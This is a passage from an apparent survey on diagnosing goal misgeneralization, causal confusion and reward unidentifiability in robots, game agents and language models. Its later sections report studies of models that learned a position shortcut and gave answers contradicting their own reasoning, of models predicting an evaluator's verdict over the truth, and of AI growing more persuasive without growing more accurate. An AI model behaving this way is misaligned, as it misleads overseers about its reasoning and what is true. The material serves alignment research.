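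The agent can show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate reward. The person picks the image that shows success, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version didn't ask the person and maximised the average of both candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

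| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

The simple rule gets the coin by accident in more than half of the levels, so Armstrong and colleagues count only the improvement over that rule. They report that the ACE agent improved on it by 16.20 points, more than four times the ordinary agent's 3.63. Some of the 12.57-point difference may come from the ACE agent's extra practice on levels with randomly placed coins. But in one level the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. Extra practice at avoiding enemies wouldn't explain that.

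The new information here is unlabelled images from the changed levels and one human choice between two candidate rewards. That choice is enough only if one of the candidates is the intended reward, so the main difficulty is generating them. Outsiders can't easily assess that step because ACE is proprietary.

### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to judge an agent's behaviour. They trained the agent, a simulated mouse, in mazes with the cheese near the upper right corner, and paused training two thirds of the way through. They then gave GPT-4 descriptions of 300 runs and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80 percent of queries, its answer included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.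 Its answers also included other risks, but the researchers chose to follow up only this one.

They next ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it in those mazes, and formed 1,800 pairs from 158 runs. They had GPT-4 pick the better run in each pair. It tended to pick whichever run came second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used its output as the reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes.

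The method improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes tested, and made no difference for the other three. The largest improvement was at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. This makes sense, because a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner lead to the same behaviour in those mazes, however good the reward model is. A more capable language model would probably judge the runs better, but it couldn't remove this limit. That would require training the mouse in some mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which Nait El Barj and Sautory ruled out because they were studying cases where designers can't change the training environment.

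GPT-4 could supervise the task without being good at it. It solved only 10 percent of the mazes it tried, but it correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, where half the runs had reached it. The researchers stated in their prompt that the cheese was the goal, so GPT-4 only had to judge which runs served that goal. The extra mazes provided runs in which the cheese and the corner were in different places.

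### Asking for help

If training provides no information about distinguishing levels, an agent may still be able to get it in deployment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert which action to take whenever the agent was uncertain. The agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. The expert was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins, so it could act correctly in the test levels.

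The agent asked for help when it was uncertain, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with those recorded in training. Asking for help worked better than acting alone under all five measures of uncertainty tested. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin along the way. It mostly asked when it reached the wall at the right-hand end of the level, because a policy of going right gives it no cause for uncertainty before then.

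Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which triggered a request when a situation looked unlike those in training. It did somewhat better, particularly when it examined the network's internal summary of the image instead of the raw image. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. The researchers suspect that random requests help because more of them come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

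To find out what was missing, they trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any of the practical methods, which shows how much room there is for improvement, though training on the test levels would be impossible in most applications. The system given raw images asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal summary asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 percent) than when it wasn't (13.4 percent), and tended to ask near ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's internal summary doesn't represent the coin, in which case no rule based on it could recognise a misplaced coin.

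This method gets its new information from an expert who knows what to do in the changed environment. In these experiments the expert was always available and asking did not reduce the agent's reward, though the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a set of test environments in which agents must learn, without contact with the expert during training, when to hand over control.

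### If the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Each of these methods depends on a correct judgement about situations that are rare or absent in training. In regret-based training, the reward provides this judgement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, and acknowledges that in practice it may not be. Designers are also least likely to have checked the reward in rare levels.

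Suppose a programmer awards the corridor's point for reaching cell 21 because the coin was there in every level they looked at. When the coin is at cell 1, a robot that always goes right has a regret of 0, so the adversary detects no fault in it. If a robot had learned to go to the coin, its regret would be 1, and the adversary would fill its store with these levels until the robot stopped going to the coin.

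Regret-based training can learn from very rare levels, so it also learns from very rare mistakes in the reward. Ordinary training is less sensitive to them. If the reward is wrong in one level in a thousand, a robot that goes to the coin everywhere loses only 0.001 on average, and ordinary training may well leave its behavior unchanged. Under minimax regret, the same robot has a regret of 1, and the priority becomes changing its behavior to fit the mistaken reward. The second theorem still holds, but it guarantees good performance on the reward as written, including the mistake.

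The other methods can go wrong in similar ways. A person who picks the wrong image commits the ACE agent to the wrong reward, and an expert with the wrong goal gives bad advice. Random errors in a language model's judgements partly cancel out over 1,800 pairs, but a consistent misunderstanding of the task doesn't.

The minimax regret researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. Until then, a designer can inspect the levels in the adversary's store. A high regret estimate means that the policy earns less reward than it could, so either the policy or the reward may be at fault. The designer can watch the highest-scoring behaviour in a sample of these levels and check whether it is what they wanted before training reinforces it.

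## Choosing the remedy that fits the failure

Each test in the earlier sections checks for one kind of fault. Someone whose policy has just failed doesn't know which kind to look for, and running every test would be slow. Following a fixed order is quicker, because the result of one test often makes others unnecessary.

### Four questions in order

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an online essay from 2022, describes four things that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can do in a new environment. It can behave incompetently, or it can do what its designers want. It can competently do something undesirable that scores highly on its original reward function, which indicates a fault in the reward. Or it can competently do something undesirable that scores poorly, which is goal misgeneralization. Adding a question about the training signal at the start and one about the data at the end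 turns this list into a procedure that also covers cloned policies and learned rewards.

1. Which signal trained the policy? It may be an expert's actions, a reward inferred from demonstrations or comparisons, or a reward that somebody wrote.
2. Is the policy still competent where it fails? If not, look for missing skills or, in a clone, for a harmful input such as the previous action.
3. If it is competent, how does the bad behaviour score on the signal that trained it? A low score means that the fault is in the policy, and a high score means that it is in the signal.
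4. If a learned reward is at fault, could more data of the same kind have exposed the error? If not, the designer needs different data or further assumptions. If so, the learner may need more data, or it may have failed to use evidence that it already had.

A cloned policy has no reward to score, so the designer compares its actions with what the expert would do in the same situation. If they differ, the designer asks whether more demonstrations would help.

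A policy is competent if it is good at achieving some outcome, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome. Competence can't mean earning a high reward, because a policy with a wrong goal would then be incompetent by definition.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that researchers trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the people watching rewarded it. The fault was in the feedback, and more judgements from the same camera would probably not have exposed it because the two behaviours looked alike from there. A second camera might have exposed it.

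The score can mislead if the policy can alter the device that computes its reward, because the policy could then earn a high score for behaviour that an intact copy of the reward function would score low. *Outer vs inner misalignment* treats such tampering as a separate category. A designer can check for it by scoring the behaviour with a copy of the reward function that the policy can't access.

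Sometimes it is unclear how the original reward would score the behaviour. A reward for winning at Go applies equally well whether the opponent is a program or a person. But when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to the situations it meets, and its behaviour might score well under one and badly under another. For these cases, the essay suggests blaming the training rewards if correcting a few of them would have prevented the failure, and the policy's inductive biases if even large changes to the rewards would have made little difference.

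### Two robots that walk away from the coin

Suppose the corridor's gate is open, the coin is in cell 5, and two robots walk from cell 11 to cell 21. Both learned by reinforcement learning in levels where the coin was always in cell 21. Robot A's reward, which an IRL learner had inferred from demonstrations, gave one point for reaching the right end. Robot B's reward was the true one, which gave one point for touching the coin.

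Both robots are competent, since they reach cell 21 in ten steps, the fewest possible. Robot A's walk scores 1 on its reward, so the fault is in the reward, while Robot B's walk scores 0 on its reward, so the fault is in the policy. Robot B needs training on levels with the coin in other places, under the same reward. Collecting demonstrations and inferring a reward from them would at best recover the reward Robot B already has.

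More demonstrations of walking to cell 21 wouldn't help Robot A, so the designer needs one with the coin somewhere else. Training Robot A in more varied levels before correcting its reward would be a mistake, because walking right would earn the full point wherever the coin was.

Correcting the reward isn't enough for Robot A either; it also needs new levels. In levels with the coin in cell 21, the old reward and the corrected one give the same point at the same step, whatever the robot does. If the designer retrained Robot A in those levels with the same starting weights and random numbers, they would get exactly the same policy. Robot A would then have Robot B's fault, a wrong goal despite a correct reward.

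If Robot A instead planned its route during deployment by using its reward function to compare possible routes, it would use the corrected reward in the new level and go to the coin. After training, a policy network no longer uses the reward.

### Which remedies work for which failures

The table shows what each remedy can do when only one of the failures is present.

| Remedy | Causal confusion | Reward unidentifiability | Goal misgeneralization |
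|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Helps if it includes counterexamples | No | Helps if it includes distinguishing levels |
| Masking inputs | Yes, if the task doesn't need them | No | Rarely |
| Interventions | Yes, with new answers from people | Yes, with new answers from people | Only as part of further training |
| New environments | Yes, if the correlation breaks there | Yes, if the candidate rewards disagree there | Yes, with the true reward there |
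| Stronger assumptions | Yes, if they are true | Yes, if they are true | Little |
| Regret-based training | Not for a clone or a learned reward | No, and it can entrench the wrong reward | Yes, if training can reach distinguishing levels |
| A corrected reward | Repairs a learned reward, not a clone | Yes, but finding it takes new information | No |

A causally confused learner may not need more data if the data it has contain rare counterexamples. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained policies only on fixed records of actions and rewards, and found that longer training on the same records consistently reduced the confusion. Their three tasks were obeying traffic lights in a small grid, finding a goal whose location in a maze was correlated with a fixed position, and racing a car whose successive actions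 were very similar.

Choosing the records well made this significantly more efficient. Gupta and colleagues trained several networks to estimate how much better each action was than the alternatives, then drew records more often where the networks' estimates differed. This method didn't require anyone to identify the misleading feature, but its benefit depended on how well those differences reflected real uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying it before collecting more data or building a larger model.

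Longer training can help because a rare counterexample gains influence as the learner fits the other comparisons. Suppose that one comparison in 100 contradicts a spurious feature, and that the feature differs by the same amount in every comparison. In preference learning, each comparison affects the feature's weight in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the learner gives to the person's choice. At the start every $p$ is one half, so the counterexample has 1 percent of the total influence. Later, $p$ may be 0.999 for the other 99 comparisons and 0.001 for the counterexample. The 99 then contribute $99\times 0.001=0.099$ and the counterexample contributes 0.999, which is 91 percent of the total.

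Masking can't show which of two rewards is right when both fit the demonstrations. Suppose an IRL learner's inputs are whether the robot is touching the coin and whether it is in cell 21. Hiding the cell leaves the coin reward, and hiding the coin leaves the right-end reward. Both rewards explain every demonstration, and robots trained on either perform equally well in the old corridor, so held-out data and trial runs there don't show which input to hide. A designer who knows that the cell is irrelevant can hide it and get the right reward, but masking is then only a way of applying that knowledge, which is a stronger assumption about the reward.

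A policy can also pursue a wrong goal without relying on any irrelevant input. Robot B may have learned to go right whenever the gate is open. A good policy needs to see the gate too, so there is nothing to mask. Robot B ignores the coin, and hiding other inputs doesn't teach it to use the coin. Masking can help when the proxy depends on an input that a good policy doesn't need, like the dish in the cheese game.

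Intervening means setting an input by hand. If a designer changes what the learner sees, the learner's response shows what it relies on but adds no information about what people want. A person's response to the changed situation is new data that can correct a clone or distinguish between two rewards that fit the earlier data equally well. Moving the coin exposes Robot B's wrong goal, but its policy changes only if it keeps training in levels where the coin has been moved.

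When data comes from several environments, it helps to record which one each example came from. Suppose a robot can't see a gate and must use a nearby lamp to guess whether it is open. When the lamp is lit, the gate is open 90 percent of the time in one building and 30 percent in another. A learner that pools equal numbers of lit-lamp cases from the two buildings will estimate 60 percent, which is wrong in both. If it knows which building each case came from, it can detect that the lamp's relation to the gate differs between buildings and look for a feature whose relation stays the same. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning such invariant predictors might help an agent find the true cause of its reward.

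Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator do not help Robot B, because its reward is already known. The nearest equivalent is an inductive bias towards the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features or produce reward more often than the intended goal, so a network that detects the coin more easily might do better. Describing the task to the robot in words might also help, since "fetch the coin" and "go to the right end" mean different things even in levels where they earn the same reward. But if the robot hears "fetch the coin" only before walks to the right, it may learn that the phrase means "walk to the right".

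For regret-based training, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the policy can train on the distinguishing levels the adversary finds, for instance in a simulator or a learned model of the world. The adversary needn't be perfect, because the guarantee on the policy's regret weakens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

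### Better planning can make a wrong goal worse

Some remedies make a policy more capable without changing its goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the state that will follow each action, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted states. Improving the transition model should make incompetent behaviour less likely. But if the reward model is biased, better predictions let the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently, so the usual ways of improving generalization may do nothing or do harm.

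Suppose a corridor robot has learned a reward model that rewards reaching the right end (cell 21), although the true reward in training was for the coin. Its transition model swaps left and right. With the coin in cell 5, the robot chooses "left" to reach cell 21, moves left and touches the coin by accident. Someone then notices that it predicts its own movements badly and corrects the transition model. The correction is accurate, but the robot now walks straight to cell 21 and gets no reward, which reveals the wrong goal that the faulty transition model had hidden.

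Making a policy more competent can reveal a wrong goal, so a designer should test for one again afterward. The clone that copies the panel light never leaves cell 11, so nobody can tell from its behaviour that it also ignores the coin. If the designer masks the light, the clone may start walking to cell 21 wherever the coin is.

Greater competence can also increase the harm caused by a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. If a policy has both faults, it is safer to fix the goal first when possible.

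### What to collect in a distinguishing situation

All three failures involve a wrong rule that agrees with the right one in nearly all of the training data. Distinguishing situations, where the two rules disagree, help with all three because data from them can favour the right rule. But placing the coin in cell 5 only creates such a situation. The learner also needs information about what to do there, and each kind of learner needs it in a different form.

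| Learner | What it needs when the coin is in cell 5 |
|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | The expert's action at each step, starting with "left" |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A demonstration by someone who can see the coin |
| Preference learning | A judgement that a run to the coin is better than a run to cell 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | The true reward, and enough exploration to reach the coin sometimes |
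| Regret-based training | The true reward, and a good estimate of the best possible return |

The same situation can be informative for one learner and useless for another. Suppose a level has a coin at each end of the corridor, and touching either coin earns the point and ends the run. Both coins are ten steps away, so a demonstrator who wants a coin may go either way. If they walk left, an IRL learner can rule out a reward for reaching the right end, because someone with that goal would never go left. A person's judgment that the two runs are equally good would also rule out that reward. But a reinforcement learner that always goes right earns the full point, so this level doesn't train it to do anything else.

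The level with two coins isn't distinguishing under the definition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, because pursuing the proxy there loses no reward under the true goal. Someone choosing levels for Robot B should therefore check how much reward the unwanted behaviour would get under the true goal in each one.

### Two faults at once

Sometimes the score falls in the middle. Suppose an inferred reward gives one point for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end, and runs are long enough to visit both. With the coin in cell 5, the best route scores 2 points. A robot that trained only with the coin in cell 21 walks right and scores 1.

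The robot's policy and its reward are both faulty. The policy earns half of what it could under that reward. The designer would notice the reward's fault from the best-scoring route, which collects the coin and then makes an unnecessary trip to cell 21. A designer who looked only at the robot's score might find one of these faults and miss the other.

The designer should fix the reward first. Training in varied levels under the existing reward would teach the robot to make the unnecessary trip, and the designer would then have to train it out again. This retraining might not fully work, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their earlier preferences after training on a new goal.

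### Whether these are separate problems

Some researchers see goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion. On this view, a learner mistakes a correlate of the reward for its cause, usually because the correlate is easier to learn, and then competently pursues it. Chen and colleagues make the similar but weaker claim that causal confusion can lead agents to pursue wrong goals, as in CoinRun. They note that past work studied it as a reason agents fail to learn any goal-directed behaviour. They describe confusion in a learned reward as essentially the same problem, occurring during reward learning.

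The clone that copies the light is causally confused but has no real goal, so causal confusion doesn't always lead to goal misgeneralization. This doesn't count against the view, which is about the reverse, whether goal misgeneralization comes from causal confusion. Robot B is a better test, because if it goes right whenever the gate is open, it has a wrong goal but doesn't rely on any irrelevant feature. The agent that hoarded keys is also hard for the view to explain, because keys do help cause the reward. The agent overvalued them in levels where it already had more than enough.

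Supporters of the view could answer that causal confusion includes any mistake about what causes the reward, such as overlooking the coin or treating a means as an end. Both agents would then be causally confused. But the term would be much less useful in practice, because calling an agent causally confused would no longer imply that there was an irrelevant input to find and remove.

Langosco and colleagues instead compare goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability. In CoinRun and their mazes, training doesn't determine which features the reward depends on, so they argue that the agent is bound to learn a wrong goal unless its inductive biases happen to match the designer's intent. This describes Robot B well. It also allows for lucky cases, such as an IRL learner that can't tell the coin reward from the right-end reward but happens to choose the coin.

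The account is harder to apply to the mouse that kept heading for the corner after the researchers had varied the cheese's position near the corner. Those mazes distinguished the cheese from the corner, so the two goals weren't tied. One could extend the account to near-ties, where the difference in reward is too small to affect the outcome of training. That seems reasonable, but the threshold depends on the training algorithm and how long it runs. In IRL, by contrast, a designer can establish an exact tie before training, from the data and the assumptions about the demonstrator.

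Tien and colleagues treat the problems as distinct because the true reward is present throughout training in goal misgeneralization, whereas a learned reward may itself be wrong. They also point out that reinforcement learning can fail because of spurious correlations even if the learned reward is perfect. Robots A and B illustrate the difference but also reveal a weakness in the argument. The two rewards gave the same points in every training level, so with the same starting weights and random numbers, the robots would have learned identical policies. Training on the true reward therefore made no difference to what Robot B learned, and the two failures had the same cause.

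The distinction is still the most useful of the three for choosing a remedy, because it predicts the effect of moving the coin around in training. Robot B's reward will then favour a policy that goes to the coin, while Robot A's will keep favouring the walk to the right. The designer needs to know this before starting to train, but can't tell the robots apart by their behaviour or by how it arose.

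### The objection to the word "misgeneralization"

Researchers have used several names for this failure. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Christiano distinguished "benign" from "malign" generalization failures in 2018. Langosco and colleagues called it "objective robustness failure" in an early version of their work. They later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues to unify the terminology and reduce the risk of confusion with reward misspecification.

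Critics object that the word "misgeneralization" implies the learner missed a correct generalization. If the coin is always in cell 21, the training levels support "go right" as well as "go to the coin", and nothing in them makes either one correct. The word may also suggest that the system began with the intended goal and then misapplied it. Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution, which optimised for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about goals such as food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Someone who uses contraception hasn't misapplied the goal of maximising their descendants, because they never had that goal.

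Another complaint is that the term covers two faults that need different remedies. A system might pursue a single concept that matches the intended one in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, and would then need a better version of that concept. Or it might have several goals that together happened to produce good behaviour in training but stop doing so when conditions change. The first difficulty would then be getting it to pursue one particular goal. The agent that collected keys and sometimes visited chests looks more like the second kind.

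Defenders of the term "misgeneralization" reply that it describes behaviour relative to what the designer intended. A programmer may say that her software did the wrong thing even if it ran exactly as written. The 2022 definitions of goals are based on behaviour, so they don't imply that the network ever represented the intended goal. One critic's alternative, "malgeneralization", would mean only that the result was unwelcome, but people might take it as short for "malicious generalization".

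This is a good defence of the word as researchers define it, but the practical risk remains. Someone who believes that the learner failed to learn something its data contained may collect more of the same data or train a larger network. Neither is likely to help Robot B, which only ever saw the coin in cell 21.

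## Diagnosing language models, and what follows for alignment

Language models are harder to diagnose than the robots and game-playing agents in the earlier sections, because almost anything in a text could be a misleading feature. But many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can use this as extra evidence by checking whether the answer follows from it.

### A model that learned to choose option A

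*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, from August 2026, reports an experiment that uses this evidence. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones that reflect common mistakes. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. In the biased version of the training, option A was correct for all 1,266 questions. The control version used the same questions with the options shuffled. Both versions rewarded choosing the correct option and using the required format, but not the quality of the reasoning.

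Every answer rewarded in the biased training was correct, so checking the questions one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong. The problem appeared when the researchers tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the control training, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67 percent right and chose A 33 percent of the time. After the biased training, it got 26 percent right, about what guessing would achieve, and chose A 99 percent of the time. The accuracy of the largest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger Qwen models stayed accurate despite the biased training, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns the shortcut of choosing A.

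The reasoning showed that models with low accuracy could often still do the maths. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two cartons of juice differed in price by $2 (option D), but then chose $3 (option A). The researchers call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured how often it happened. For the table, a separate language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The last column shows the biased models after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

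| Model | Control training | Biased training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A model that always chooses A gets about three quarters of the shuffled questions wrong, so 65.9 percent is close to the highest possible rate. A stricter check, which only compares the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19 percent for the same model. The true rate is uncertain, but the stricter check found no such cases in the control version of the model.

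### Which label fits, and what would settle it

We can diagnose most of this case with the previous section's questions. A person wrote the reward, and it was correct. Many of the biased models could still do the maths. On the shuffled test, choosing A earns the points for a correct answer only about a quarter of the time, so the fault is in the policy, not the reward. The paper's title uses the term "reward hacking", which usually describes bad behaviour that earns a high reward, but this behaviour earns a low reward on the shuffled test.

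"Goal misgeneralization" fits well under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a model that reasons correctly can do the intended task and its choices are consistent with the goal of choosing A. It fits less well under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, which depends on whether the behaviour looks more like that of an agent or of a device following a fixed rule, since "always output A" is about as simple as a fixed rule can be. The label is also doubtful for the smallest Qwen model. Its decoupling rate fell from 22 to 17 percent after the biased training, so its wrong answers may just reflect poor maths.

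"Causal confusion" also fits if we think of the model as choosing between texts. The researchers asked models to choose between killing people for money and honest work as a career. After biased training, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose killing in 84 percent of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Its choice depended on the option's position rather than its content. But the usual remedy for causal confusion, hiding the misleading input, would not help here because a model can answer A every time without using any input.

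Strictly speaking, reward unidentifiability doesn't arise, since nobody was inferring a reward. But anyone who tried to infer the goal from the biased training data would find that "choose the correct answer" and "choose A" fit the data equally well, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Some questions about these models need further tests. Option A is normally listed first, so a model may have learned to choose either the letter A or the first option. Printing option A third would show which. Asking for the answer as a number, without any options, would show more directly whether a model can still solve the problem. A tester could also replace the model's reasoning with someone else's and see whether the chosen letter changes. If it never does, the reasoning has no influence on the choice.

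These tests would affect how we describe the fault more than how we fix it, since shuffling the options is the obvious remedy in every case. After shuffling, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered almost completely on the maths questions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one didn't. On 50 questions from other subjects, two of the smaller model's three retrained copies still chose A about 84 percent of the time, and the smaller model still picked the killing option in 70 percent of attempts when that was option A. A developer should therefore check a repaired model on tasks that the repair didn't cover. The tests outside maths were small. The correlation in training was also perfect, and a weaker correlation might have had less effect.

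### When the evaluator is right throughout training

Separating the truth from what a competent evaluator believes is much harder than shuffling the order of four options, because the evaluator provides the labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, studies this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things that the people asking can't observe. An answer is honest in this sense if the system considers it the most probable one.

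The paper describes the environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decisions and its objective. A distribution shift is then an intervention that changes how some of the variables arise. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ a rival objective and $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions available in training. There is goal-environment ambiguity between the two objectives if

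$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U)=\Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S,$$

where $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ is the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ under condition $\sigma$. The biased maths training meets this definition, because choosing A every time is the only optimal way to pick an option under both objectives.

An agent misgeneralizes its goal under new conditions if it was optimal for $U$ in all the training conditions, but under the new ones it is optimal for some $\tilde U$ and performs very badly as measured by $U$. This definition is more precise about capability than the 2022 definitions, but much stricter. For example, it excludes a game-playing agent that sometimes falls into a pit in training. It also leaves "very badly" undefined.

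As the first section explained, if training may return any capable agent that is optimal in training, it may return one with the rival goal. The main theorem applies this result to honesty. In the paper's example, a model learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and gets every one right. A model that reports whether each program works and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict both match all 1,000 labels. Both are then given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model reports the bug, while the other calls the program correct, even if it has detected the bug.

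Predictable mistakes by the engineer during training make the problem worse. If the engineer missed the same kind of bug in 20 of the 1,000 programs, the honest model would score 980 and the model that predicts the engineer would still score 1,000. The paper proves that when an evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this way, *every* optimal agent predicts the evaluator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if the engineer mislabels 5 percent of programs at random, the true label is still the best guess of what the engineer will write.

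There is some evidence that real training can reward persuasion instead of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without becoming more accurate.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about a faultless evaluator depends most on the assumption that training is indifferent between capable agents. The paper counts training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. So the result is partly about what developers can rule out, and doesn't show how often training would produce a model that predicts its evaluator. If "report what you believe" were easier for networks to learn than "work out what the engineer would think", honest models might be the usual outcome. The reverse is also possible, and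 we can't determine which is true from the training labels.

The theorem also requires an evaluator who errs in at least one condition outside training, as any human evaluator surely does. Better evaluation helps, but the theorem still applies. For example, developers could plant bugs in some programs and label those programs from their own records instead of asking the engineer. This would expose a model that merely predicts the engineer's answers, but a model that predicts the new labelling process would still score perfectly and would make the same errors as that process.

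Inspecting the network might avoid this limit, since the proof covers only feedback on behaviour. If researchers could read what a network represents about a program, they could compare it with the network's answer. The paper mentions such methods as future work and doesn't offer a solution.

Some of the other assumptions make the task easier than it would be in practice. One is that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Another is that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. A system that divided up the world differently might have no belief that matches the question. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its score, which would exclude a robot that changes its surroundings.

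### Misspecified or misgeneralized

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways for misalignment to arise. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal someone gives a system is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, and goal misgeneralization occurs when a system draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Reward unidentifiability does not clearly fit either category, and other authors have classified it as misspecification in some cases and misgeneralization in others.

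*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes misalignment to incorrect or underspecified specifications, and classifies the underspecified cases as goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misspecification as often due to underspecification, and adds that goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization can occur together.

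Both can be right, because the ambiguity can enter at different stages. Robot A in the previous section is a case of misspecification, since it trained on a wrong reward that fit the demonstrations. Robot B had the correct reward but misgeneralized, learning the wrong goal from levels that fit more than one. A designer who knows only that the data were ambiguous can't yet tell whether to correct the reward.

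The engineer's example is harder to classify because the diagnosis depends on the objective. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict has misgeneralized if the objective is to report the truth, because it does badly on that objective when the engineer is wrong. If the objective is to match the engineer's verdict, the same model scores perfectly on every program and the fault is in the objective. Both objectives give identical labels in training, so the training record can't show which one the model was trained on. The theorem's proof uses these objectives as $U$ and $\tilde U$. Either way, the developer needs reliable labels for programs that the engineer misjudges.

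Similar borderline cases have led some researchers to play down the distinction. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, notes that goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell from reward hacking in specific cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats misgeneralization, misspecification and reward hacking as names for a similar underlying mechanism, with technical differences. That may be precise enough for discussing how people lose control of systems, but not for choosing a repair, because varied training under a wrong reward only teaches the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

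### Whether larger models grow out of causal confusion

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge fixed collection, a stage called pretraining. According to a 2022 argument, enlarging the model and the collection may not cure causal confusion. The online reply *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* quotes the argument's main example, in which people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out, but the data don't record the weather.

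Suppose that on sunny days everyone wears shorts and 80 percent of people buy ice cream, while on other days 20 percent wear shorts and 10 percent buy ice cream. Wearing shorts has no effect on what anyone buys. In a city where half the days are sunny, a person in shorts buys ice cream 68 percent of the time. In a city where one day in ten is sunny, the figure is 35 percent. As with the lamp in the previous section, no single estimate is right for both cities, and pooling more data doesn't help unless the model can tell which city each example came from.

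The second part of the argument is that such a model can mislead people who use it to make decisions. In the first city, 45 percent of people buy ice cream, and handing out shorts at random wouldn't change that. A model that treats its 68 percent prediction for people in shorts as the effect of wearing them would recommend handing them out. Language models learn to predict what people wrote, but when they act, their outputs create situations that their training data doesn't cover. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a later comment, makes the same distinction between predicting a static dataset and predicting the consequences of one's own actions.

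One reply is that text contains much explicit causal knowledge. A model that reads medical papers can learn that smoking causes cancer without running a trial, much as most people learn science from books. Sceptics answer that people also experiment from infancy, and that reproducing causal statements doesn't guarantee reliable causal reasoning.

Another reply is that a large network can infer what the data leave out. A passage about shorts may also mention sunscreen or a beach, so the network can guess the weather. On this view, true causal patterns also summarise the data more compactly than shallow ones, so a model should eventually drop the shallow ones as it has to account for more data. Defenders of the original argument responded that a model can propose hidden causes but can't confirm them without experiments or labels showing where the data came from. That is a fair point about certainty,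 but a good guess about the weather would still remove much of the error in practice.

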